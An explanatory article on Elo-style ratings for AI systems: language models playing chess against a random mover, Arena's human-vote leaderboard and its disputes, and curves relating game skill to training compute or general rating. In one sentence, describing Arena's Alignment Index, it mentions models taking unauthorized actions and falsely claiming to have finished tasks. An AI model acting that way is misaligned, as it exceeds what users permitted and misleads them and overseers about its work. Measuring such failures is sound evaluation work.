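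The result is hard to turn into a rating. A player on a Lichess forum points out in *this is the same stockfish we have here?* that nobody knows how many rating points a missing piece is worth at this level. Engines are also not designed for handicap games. When they are a piece down, they still exchange pieces, which a human would avoid because it makes the missing piece matter more. An engine's score in handicap games may therefore understate its strength in normal chess.

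### Random play as a floor

At the bottom of the scale, evaluators often use a program that picks legal moves at random. This program has no skill, but a player can do worse by breaking the rules.

Kolasani and colleagues had 44 language models play 30 games each against a random player. On its turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it took ten exchanges without moving, or gave three invalid replies in a row. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw. The results differed greatly between reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and the rest:

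| Result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The random player hardly ever won by playing chess. It won because its opponents failed to give a valid move.

These failures lower the ratings considerably. With draws counted as half a win, the non-reasoning models scored about 13% on average, which would put them 330 points below the random player. In the games they finished, they scored 46%, which would put them only 26 points below. So roughly 300 points of the gap came from failures to follow instructions, assuming the unfinished games would have gone like the others.

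But rule-following does not explain all the results. Qwen2.5-Max never lost through an invalid reply, yet it won no games, drew 29 and lost one by checkmate. Its games lasted almost to the move limit on average, so it could keep making legal moves but could not beat an opponent with no plan. The models also differed in chess skill. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, made a serious blunder on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini on its medium setting.

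Asking for moves in a simpler way could raise a model's score considerably. On its low setting, o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard test. It scored 96.7% when the prompt directly included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. Its lead over the random player rose from about 175 rating points to about 585, though both figures are uncertain because each comes from only 30 games. Grok 3 Mini gained less, going from 61.7% to 71.7%.

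The models also differed in how much help they needed with the rules. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose to 86.7%. Whether an evaluator provides the list could therefore change how two models rank.

The strongest model that the researchers then tested against a calibrated engine was o3 on its low setting, with the rating of about 758 mentioned earlier. That was close enough to the bottom of the scale for the test's rules to matter a great deal. The project's public leaderboard, LLM Chess, now plots how far a model gets into a game before breaking the rules separately from how often it wins. It leaves the rating blank for a model that has only won or only lost.

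### Newer language models

Many of those models are now old, and the best current ones are far above the floor. ChessBenchLLM includes models released up to November 2026, and publishes the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt:

| Player | Legal moves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 99.8% | 2243 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 99.5% | 1996 |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1334 |
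| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 99.2% | 681 |
| Random player | 100% | 400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no reasoning | 95.0% | 303 |
| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.8% | −500 |

Among the models that almost always move legally, ratings differ by more than 1,500 points, so the difference must reflect something other than knowing the rules. Among lower-rated models, ratings fall along with the share of legal moves.

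A small share of illegal moves can greatly lower a rating, because a second illegal move loses the game. If the chance of an illegal move is the same on every turn, a model that moves legally 99% of the time would forfeit about 6% of its 40-move games. At 95% it would forfeit about 60%, and at 90% more than 90%. A model could therefore choose good moves most of the time and still have a worse rating than a player that makes random legal moves.

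The random player has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on ChessBenchLLM, and 70 of the 136 language-model entries are rated below it. Most of these are older models or models running without reasoning. In games from December 2025 that ChessBenchLLM has published, Grok 3 Mini lost to the random player twice by making illegal moves, after nine or ten moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited in the same way after 73 moves.

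The random player's rating of 400 is a convention, but models can fall well below it. ChessBenchLLM says it sets no minimum because many early models would otherwise share the same rating despite real differences between them. The software most likely imposes one anyway, since three models are listed at exactly −500 even though one has won 10% of its games and another only 5%.

Playing against random moves may also be harder for a language model than it looks. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by random moves from the start, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, their moves in the least familiar positions were no better than random on average, and illegal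 moves became much more common. An opponent that moves at random soon produces positions that no human game contains, so it may lead to illegal moves that the model would not make against a sensible opponent.

Pleiss and colleagues' comparison with random play mixes weak moves with illegal ones. They penalized an illegal move as severely as being checkmated, but their random player chose only legal moves. A model could therefore match the random player's average score by playing well on most turns and illegally on a few.

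Chess puzzles reduce the problem, because a model that makes an illegal move fails one question instead of losing a whole game. Epoch AI (2026) runs a puzzle set in which the player has to find the single best move in each position. It also gave a sample to human players, most with US ratings between 1700 and 2400, and the best two solved 75%. Puzzles can't show whether a model can play a full game, because the model never has to follow a plan from one move to the next.

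## Ratings from human votes and the crowded top of the Arena leaderboard

In chess, the rules determine who wins, but when people compare answers from two chatbots, the winner is the chatbot whose answer they prefer. The ratings therefore depend on what those people notice and like. The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, which launched as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena.

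### From votes to ratings

A user types a prompt on Arena and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The user votes for one answer or calls it a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to all these votes.

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more formatting. To separate this from the rest of the answer's appeal, an evaluator can add a term for style:

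log-odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B)/174 + β(x_A − x_B)

Here x measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and β is how strongly that feature sways voters. The fit estimates β along with the ratings. Suppose A scores 60% against B, a lead of 70 points, but writes longer answers. If the extra length accounts for 40 of those points, A's adjusted lead is 30.

The adjusted ratings predict votes between answers of similar style. They can overcorrect, because the extra text in a longer answer sometimes makes it better. The right adjustment also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary rating model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Arena has also tried controlling for sentiment, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive.

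### The standings in November 2026

On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard published by Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. The top was crowded:

| Place | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1493 |

The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place gives the leader an expected score of about 55% against the fifteenth-place model. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, was level with the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Further down, GPT-4.5 Preview ranked 96th and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting ranked 113th, although OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months later.

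A shortage of votes doesn't explain the crowding at the top. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from March, gives a margin of error of 9 points for a model with about 5,000 votes and 3 points for one with 103,000. Adjacent models could easily swap places, but more votes would be very unlikely to widen a 34-point gap to 200. About 50,000 votes came in between Arena's updates of November 18 and November 22, and the leader's rating moved by one point.

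The top has also risen slowly. On LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place with a rating of 1451. The best model of November 2026 was rated only 76 points higher. If the scale stayed the same, that model would have an expected score of 61% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because Arena changed how it filters votes and fits ratings to them between the two dates.

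The top scores may be close because the leading models are nearly equal at answering the questions people bring to Arena, or seem so to the people voting. They aren't equally good at everything. GPT-6 Astra was outside the top 15, which puts it at least 9 points below Claude Fable 5.1, yet it designed a much stronger robot in *ArtifactArena*.

### What random votes do to a rating gap

Some voters click without reading, and others can't tell which answer is better. Suppose that 40% of votes are random and the rest follow the models' true ratings. If a model's true expected score against an opponent is p, its measured score is

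s = 0.6p + 0.2

Even a model that always gives the better answer scores only 80%, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points.

| True gap | True score | Measured score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 58% | 59 |
| 200 | 76% | 66% | 112 |
| 400 | 91% | 75% | 187 |
| 800 | 99% | 79% | 234 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 241 |

Collecting more votes doesn't help, because it only measures the smaller gap more precisely.

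The limit applies to two models that face each other directly, so with noisy judges the measured size of a large gap depends on which models meet. If A is truly 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, each of those gaps appears as 187. Ratings based on these two pairs alone would put A 373 points above C, while direct votes between A and C would put it 234 points above.

Noise spread evenly over all the votes can't explain much of the crowding. If 40% of votes were random, the true gap between first and fifteenth place would be about 57 points instead of the observed 34. For a true gap of 200 points to appear as 34, about 81% of votes would have to be random. No direct comparison could then show a gap of more than about 66 points, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 4 Carbon's 222-point lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model.

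The noise may be greater among the top models, though. A voter who easily spots a poor answer may be unable to choose between two excellent ones, especially on a subject they don't know well. That would compress the top of the leaderboard but not the rest. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose voting looked arbitrary. This should filter out careless voters, but not careful ones who can't check the answers.

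Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI and so has a stake in the result, analyzed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The votes weren't necessarily random, because voters who consistently prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a correct one would disagree with Surge AI but agree with each other.

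### Easy prompts and ties

A tie gives each model half a point, the same as a random vote does on average. If 40% of votes are ties, the highest possible score is again 80%. Ties were nearly that common in the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, especially on easy questions. Easy prompts should therefore narrow the gaps between ratings, even if every judge is careful.

Other signs also suggest that the prompts are a limited test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, reports that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long tasks. In a sample of about 197,000 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, on average a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Arena has since capped how many votes it counts for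 the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

More demanding subjects don't necessarily spread the models' ratings out. On Arena's list for software and IT questions, also from November 22, first and fifteenth place were 22 points apart, compared with 34 on the overall list. Many software questions are easy too, so this is only weak evidence that harder prompts wouldn't widen the gaps. GPT-4.5 Preview (135th) still ranked above GPT-5 (144th) on this list.

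### Taste and capability

When both answers are good enough, voters may choose based on taste. Greater capability then adds little to a model's rating, though being more likable can still raise it.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version on the leaderboard that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI describes the experimental version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Willison also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying the released version had no such tuning and so was "further down".

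The difference seems to have been large. In sample ratings that LMArena published with its ranking code, the experimental version was 12 points below OpenAI's o3. On the November 2026 leaderboard, o3 was 119th and the released Maverick was 260th.

Singh and colleagues tested something similar by fine-tuning three copies of a small language model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

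| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 Elo points, and general knowledge did not improve with it. Arena objected that the experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes, so it does not show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some gain seems likely because ArenaHard's rankings closely match those from human votes.

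Voters' taste is a source of error when someone reads the rating as a measure of how capable a model is. But if the aim is to find the chatbot that people most enjoy using, their taste is what the evaluator wants to measure. A presentation of *Chatbot Arena* by its creators describes human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

### The dispute over private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private models before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could publish only the score of the model it chose to release.

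Choosing the highest of several scores inflates a rating, because the top score is partly due to luck. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena disagrees, putting the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that an earlier form of the simulation just drew scores from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers had picked.

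Arena's figure is about right if luck is the only advantage. A rating based on 3,000 votes between equal models has a standard error of about 6 points, or 5 if a third of the votes are ties. The luckiest of 50 identical models should be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, which is 12 to 14 points. A gain of 50 points requires real differences in how much voters like the variants.

Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is good. It also argues, correctly, that new votes soon remove any luck from the score, but they don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that best suits Arena's voters. A company that tests 27 variants is more likely to find one that suits those voters well than a company that tests only one, even if its models are no more capable.

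Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to publish only its higher score benefits from chance. A small bias matters when the top of the leaderboard is this crowded. In November 2026, an extra 11 points would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from eighth place to third.

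They also disagree about whether the rules were public. Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many variants as an unstated policy. Arena points to rules that LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, published in March of that year. Those rules allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But Arena's reply promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about this.

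Both sides have something at stake. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, including banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting each company's private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised after the dispute, expressly allows companies to test multiple variants, and Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows this.

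Arena did act on other complaints. The audit had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ratings if users' questions change over time, because a retired model's rating reflects only the older questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. Since June 2025, Arena has kept a public list of retired models.

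Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons that occur often. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the rankings.

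Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that if a model gets a score before its release, the company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, so this rule would prevent a repeat of the Maverick case.

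### Harder prompts and expert users

Arena has tried to separate the top models by changing which votes count. In May 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a separate ranking based on more complex prompts. By late 2025 about a third of all prompts qualified as hard. Arena then introduced a stricter category, Arena Expert, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning.

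LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert ratings of 139 models as of December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1460 and Grok 4.1 1465. On expert prompts, they were rated 1545 and 1440. Claude's expected score against Grok was therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

This pair is the most favorable case for the method, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any other model. Expert prompts brought some other models closer together. Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points, while the older Gemini 2.5 models gained 14 to 40. GPT-4.5 Preview lost 17 points and the GPT-5 models gained, which fits the idea that GPT-4.5 owes part of its high general rating to taste. Expert prompts change the order of the models as well as the distances between them, so a wider gap isn't always a more precise measurement of the same difference.

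It's also hard to tell why the expert ratings differ. Arena judges expertise from the prompt, assuming that someone who asks an expert question is an expert, so the category changes both the questions and the voters. The gap between Claude and Grok could be larger there because harder questions reveal real differences, or because the people who ask them are better judges.

Ratings based on fewer votes are less precise. If a model has a margin of error of 3 points on the full leaderboard, and 5.5% of its votes are on expert prompts, its margin for those prompts would be about 13 points. A gap of 105 points would still be clear, but many smaller gaps would not.

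Another change deals with ties. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and Arena counts only votes that choose a winner. This should spread the models out if people who would have called a tie have a slight preference, but it doesn't change the expected scores if they pick at random. The new votes were also biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both biases as it does for style.

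### Rating models on tasks

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which rates models on longer tasks that users give them. Besides votes, it uses signs of success or failure, such as whether people download the files a model produces, express disapproval or have to try again. A separate Alignment Index, added in October, tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

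Two of these measures worked poorly for the strongest models. The steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to pass. Arena noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections but that the score didn't reflect this. In September 2026, it began counting every turn it could judge. The next month, it replaced a measure of how quickly models recovered from command-line errors with one of how rarely they made them. Many models' scores shifted after that change, though this alone doesn't mean the best ones are now further apart.

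## Curves that relate general capability to skill at one game

As an AI system becomes more capable, its rating at a particular game often stays flat, then rises, then levels off. This curve is easiest to interpret when we know what both flat ends mean. For some board games, we know the top end is perfect play because a computer can achieve it, but on Arena nobody knows how good the best possible answer would be.

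### The Hex experiment

Jones chose Hex because its board size and difficulty are easy to vary and it is easy to program to run fast on graphics processors. He used boards of up to 9 by 9 because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on those. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself. A search looks ahead from each position to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them.

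The networks varied in size and training time, and they trained on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages. Every pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games, with each snapshot moving first in half of them, which made about 700 million games in total. MoHex's perfect play is set at zero on the rating scale, and the best networks were about level with it. The first player can always win at Hex with perfect play, so two perfect players who swap sides win one game each.

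For each amount of training computation, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. These best ratings follow a curve that is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again:

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430b − 4400, but never below 570 − 270b or above 0

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and b is the width of the board. The lower limit is the rating of random play, and the upper limit is that of perfect play. On a 9-by-9 board, the rating starts to rise from −1860 at about 4 trillion operations and reaches zero at about 16,000 trillion. Jones rounds the slope to 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation. Adding one to the width of the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

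Jones also writes that the range from random to perfect play grows by 500 points with each step up in board size, but this is probably a mistake. His fitted formula gives 270 points per step, so the range grows from 240 points on the smallest board to 1,860 on the largest. This is close to the range of about 2,000 he gives elsewhere for the largest board, whereas six steps of 500 points would add 3,000.

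A range of 2,000 points is hard to measure in direct games because a random player would win only about one game in 100,000 against a perfect one. The main ratings therefore rely on chains of intermediate opponents, which could distort them if the game is not transitive. To check this, Jones had every snapshot play 64,000 games against a single top-rated opponent. The resulting curves were noisier but similar in shape, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in computation instead of 510. The shape therefore seems more reliable than the exact numbers.

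Jones also found that the formula predicted results on larger boards when he fitted it only to small ones. The error shrank rapidly as he added more small boards to the fit.

A trained network's rating also rises along a similar S-shaped curve as it searches more positions before each move. With ten times as much training, a network could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. A curve relating training to playing strength therefore applies only to a particular amount of search.

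### Scaling in other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated this kind of experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to get five pieces in a row. They trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes, repeating the training six times for each size, and calculated ratings from games among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation until the agents approached perfect play.

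Researchers have since found similar straight lines outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* tested Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold increase in training computation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | Jones |
| Connect Four | 220 | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | 220 | Neumann and Gros |
| Starpilot | 241 | *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* |
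| Craftax | 224 | *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* |

A player's Bradley-Terry strength grows as a power of its training computation. Dividing these slopes by 400 gives the exponent, which is about 1.3 for Hex and 0.55 for Connect Four. A Hex player with twice its opponent's training computation should therefore win about 71% of games, while a Connect Four player with the same advantage should score about 59%.

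It isn't clear why the Hex slope is so much steeper. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be the type of game or the type of network. Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width, so the slope may reflect the training method as much as the game.

The upper plateau in Connect Four is easier to explain because a solver can play the game perfectly. The largest networks came within 10 points of the solver's rating, so they had almost no room to improve. Some weak networks never won a game against the solver, and their ratings from those games alone were minus infinity. Neumann and Gros dealt with this by making the solver choose worse moves to varying degrees, which provided opponents of different strengths. The ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as before.

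Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite earlier research that found a similar relationship in the history of chess and Go programs. They argue that in a game without draws, a player's strength could in principle increase without limit against a fixed opponent. This is possible if the opponent always makes the same mistakes, because a better player could then win every game. Hex has no draws, but its ratings still have a ceiling because a random player occasionally finds all the right moves, so even perfect play can't reduce the random player's chance of winning to zero.

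A straight line can also fail before an agent reaches a game's ceiling. In the study of Starpilot and Craftax, researchers fitted lines to runs of up to 10^17 operations, then trained an agent for each game with 100 times as much computation. The lines overestimated both agents' ratings by about 80 points. The curves may have started to bend, but part of the shortfall could come from the choice of network size, since the researchers tried only one size per game at that scale. The Craftax agent scored 54% on the benchmark, so it still had room to improve.

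### The two-plateau curve

Computation is less useful for comparing commercial language models. Companies often keep the amount secret, and some use it more efficiently than others. Engels and colleagues instead use a model's Arena rating as its general rating, a single number for broad capability. They relate this to its domain rating, which measures skill at one game, with a curve that they call the Double ReLU:

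E(g) = E_1 + α[ReLU(g − g_1) − ReLU(g − g_2)]

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The other symbols are:

- g is the model's general rating, and E(g) is its predicted domain rating.
- E_1 is the domain rating on the lower plateau.
- g_1 is the general rating at which skill at the game starts to improve.
- g_2 is the general rating at which improvement stops.
- α is the number of domain points gained for each general point between g_1 and g_2.

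The rating on the upper plateau, E_2, follows from the others and equals E_1 + α(g_2 − g_1).

Suppose E_1 is 800, α is 2, g_1 is 1150 and g_2 is 1350. A model with a general rating of 1100 is below both bends, so both ReLU terms are zero and its domain rating is 800. At 1250, the first term is 100 and the second is still zero, so the domain rating is 800 + 2 × 100 = 1000. At 1400, the terms are 250 and 50, and their difference of 200 gives a domain rating of 1200. At 1500, the terms are 350 and 150, so the difference and the domain rating are unchanged.

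| General rating | Domain rating | Expected score on Arena against the model in the row above | Expected score at the game against the model in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 800 | – | – |
| 1250 | 1000 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1400 | 1200 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1500 | 1200 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Voters would still prefer the strongest model's answers to the next-strongest model's, but the two would play the game equally well.

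When α is above 1, as it is here, a lead in general capability becomes a larger lead at the game. The lead shrinks when α is below 1, and if α were zero, general capability would not affect skill at the game.

### The counting-to-21 test

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on Counting-to-21, a game in which players take turns raising a running count by 1 to 4 until someone reaches 21. It is a simple form of Nim, a family of games that mathematicians solved more than a century ago.

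The winning strategy is to reach 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. After reaching one of these counts, the player can always reach the next by adding 5 − k when the opponent adds k. For example, if the count is 11 and the opponent adds 3, the player adds 2 to reach 16. The opponent can't get from 16 to 21 in one turn, so the player can reach 21 first. The first player can start by adding 1, so they always win with perfect play.

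Each language model wrote a Python program that read the moves so far and output the next move, and the programs then played each other. The game ratings followed the three phases the curve predicts, although some of the weaker models fit poorly. Engels and colleagues think the poor fit may be because Arena scores partly reflect what people like in an answer.

The rules of the game show how large the rising part could be. Suppose a program knows only the last few of the five key counts and guesses before that, with a one-in-four chance of guessing each one correctly. It plays a perfect opponent and moves first in half the games:

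| Key counts the program knows | Chance of winning when it moves first | Rating gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 | 1,324 |
| 21 | 1 in 256 | 1,083 |
| 16 and 21 | 1 in 64 | 842 |
| 11, 16 and 21 | 1 in 16 | 597 |
| 6, 11, 16 and 21 | 1 in 4 | 338 |
| All five | Certain | 0 |

A programmer who worked backward from 21 would improve in steps of about 240 points, with a larger step at the end. But someone who notices that the key counts are five apart can write the whole strategy at once, which would raise the rating by more than 1,300 points. Neither path is a straight line, but ratings across many language models could still rise gradually if more capable models are more likely to find all or part of the strategy.

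### Choosing a shape with 14 models

The models in a study may not cover the whole curve. Engels and colleagues give the example of rating every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at chess. All of them could probably learn the rules and none would play perfectly, so the data would show only the rising part. The researchers therefore consider four shapes for their later games:

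- a straight line, with two adjustable numbers
- a line with a lower plateau, with three
- a line with an upper plateau, with three
- the full two-plateau curve, with four

The full curve can always fit at least as well as the others, because it can imitate them by moving its bends beyond the data. To avoid choosing it automatically, the researchers use the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which penalizes each adjustable number:

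AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the shape, and L is the probability of the observed data under the shape's best-fitting version. The shape with the lowest AIC is preferred. An extra adjustable number lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

With 14 models and normally distributed errors, AIC is a fairly low bar. An extra parameter has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 13%, and the full curve has to reduce it by 25% compared with a straight line. A stricter version of AIC, often used for small samples, would raise the second figure to about 41%.

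The study used 14 models, although it left one of them out of some games. Their Arena scores ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. If the bends were at 1150 and 1350, as in the worked example, only two models would be below the lower bend and two above the upper one. Each plateau would depend on two models, and one unusual result could move a bend or remove it. The models aren't very independent either, since 11 of the 14 came from Google or Meta.

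Fourteen models are enough to show whether skill at a game generally rises with Arena score. They can also suggest a plateau if the slope changes a lot, but they are too few to locate its edge precisely. A straight line can have the lowest AIC even if the game has plateaus, because the models may all lie between them.

### Whether a smooth curve fits as well

AIC can compare only the shapes that researchers give it, and none of the four is smooth. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship may not be linear and describe the straight middle section as a simplification. A natural alternative is an S-curve:

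E(g) = E_1 + (E_2 − E_1)/(1 + e^(−(g − m)/s))

The general rating at the midpoint is m, and s sets how gradual the rise is. This curve and the two-plateau curve both have four adjustable numbers, so whichever fits better would have the lower AIC.

The two shapes can be very hard to tell apart. With m at 1250 and s at 36, the S-curve closely follows the worked example:

| General rating | Two-plateau curve | S-curve |
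|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 800 | 806 |
| 1150 | 800 | 823 |
| 1250 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1350 | 1200 | 1177 |
| 1400 | 1200 | 1194 |
| 1500 | 1200 | 1200 |

The curves never differ by more than about 25 points. A rating from 100 games between equal players has a standard error of about 35 points, so an evaluator would need many more games per model to tell which curve is right. Testing more models near the bends would also help, because the curves differ most there.

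Jones had the same problem with far more data. S-curves fitted the Hex results as well as the version with sharp bends. He thought a smooth curve was arguably more realistic, but he chose the version with sharp bends because its slope and end points are easier to interpret. That is a good reason to use it in a summary, but it isn't evidence that improvement stops at a particular point.

The choice of curve matters more when researchers predict results beyond their data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two language models' benchmark scores during training, plotted against the logarithm of computation. The two fits were often almost identical over the range of the data. The researchers then continued training until they had used nearly twice as much computation. One model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other leveled off as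 the S-curve predicted. These were benchmark scores, but for Elo ratings too, a good fit in the middle of the curve is little help in predicting where the top is.

### Errors in the general rating

The curve also depends on how well the general rating measures capability. If 40% of Arena votes are random, for example, small rating gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size. A game rating that rises by 1.2 points for each true point of general rating would then appear to rise by 2. An α above 1 may therefore reflect noisy voting on Arena rather than a game where capability helps unusually much.

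The distortion is worse if only the top of the general scale is compressed, as the crowding on Arena suggests it might be. Suppose a model's domain rating rises by one point for each point of true capability between 1150 and 1500. Suppose also that Arena measures capability correctly up to 1300, but above that its rating rises by only one point for every four points of true capability. A model with a true capability of 1500 would then have an Arena rating of 1350. The domain rating would rise by 350 points over only 200 Arena points, so a straight line between the bends would have an α of 1.75 instead of 1. The upper bend would also appear 150 points too low on the Arena scale.

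Compressing the general rating narrows the curve horizontally, which makes the rising part steeper but leaves the flat parts flat, so it can't create an upper plateau. If a domain rating levels off while the Arena rating is still rising, something other than this compression must be the cause.

Errors that differ from model to model have the opposite effect on the slope. Some models are rated higher on Arena than their capability justifies because people like their style, and others are rated lower. This spreads the points out horizontally and makes a fitted line too shallow. The 14 Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 81 points. If they included error from voters' taste with a standard deviation of 40 points, a straight-line fit would underestimate the slope by about a quarter. The same errors would make sharp bends in the curve look smoother.

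Compression and differences in taste could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Researchers could test how much they matter by refitting the curve with another measure of general capability, such as an average over many benchmarks, and checking whether the same plateaus appear.

### What else can cause a plateau

Ratings can plateau even when a game leaves room for better play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the ratings of networks trained on checkers and Oware, an African board game, rose with network size and then fell. The Oware networks had not reached the game's ceiling, because others trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

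The researchers traced the decline in Oware to the positions in the networks' training data. Players remove pieces during the game, so many games end in the same few positions. The largest networks became better at judging these common endings but lost what they had learned about openings, which matter more. This explanation may be incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. None of the four shapes that Engels and colleagues considered allows for a decline, so choosing among them by AIC could have classified such results as an upper plateau.

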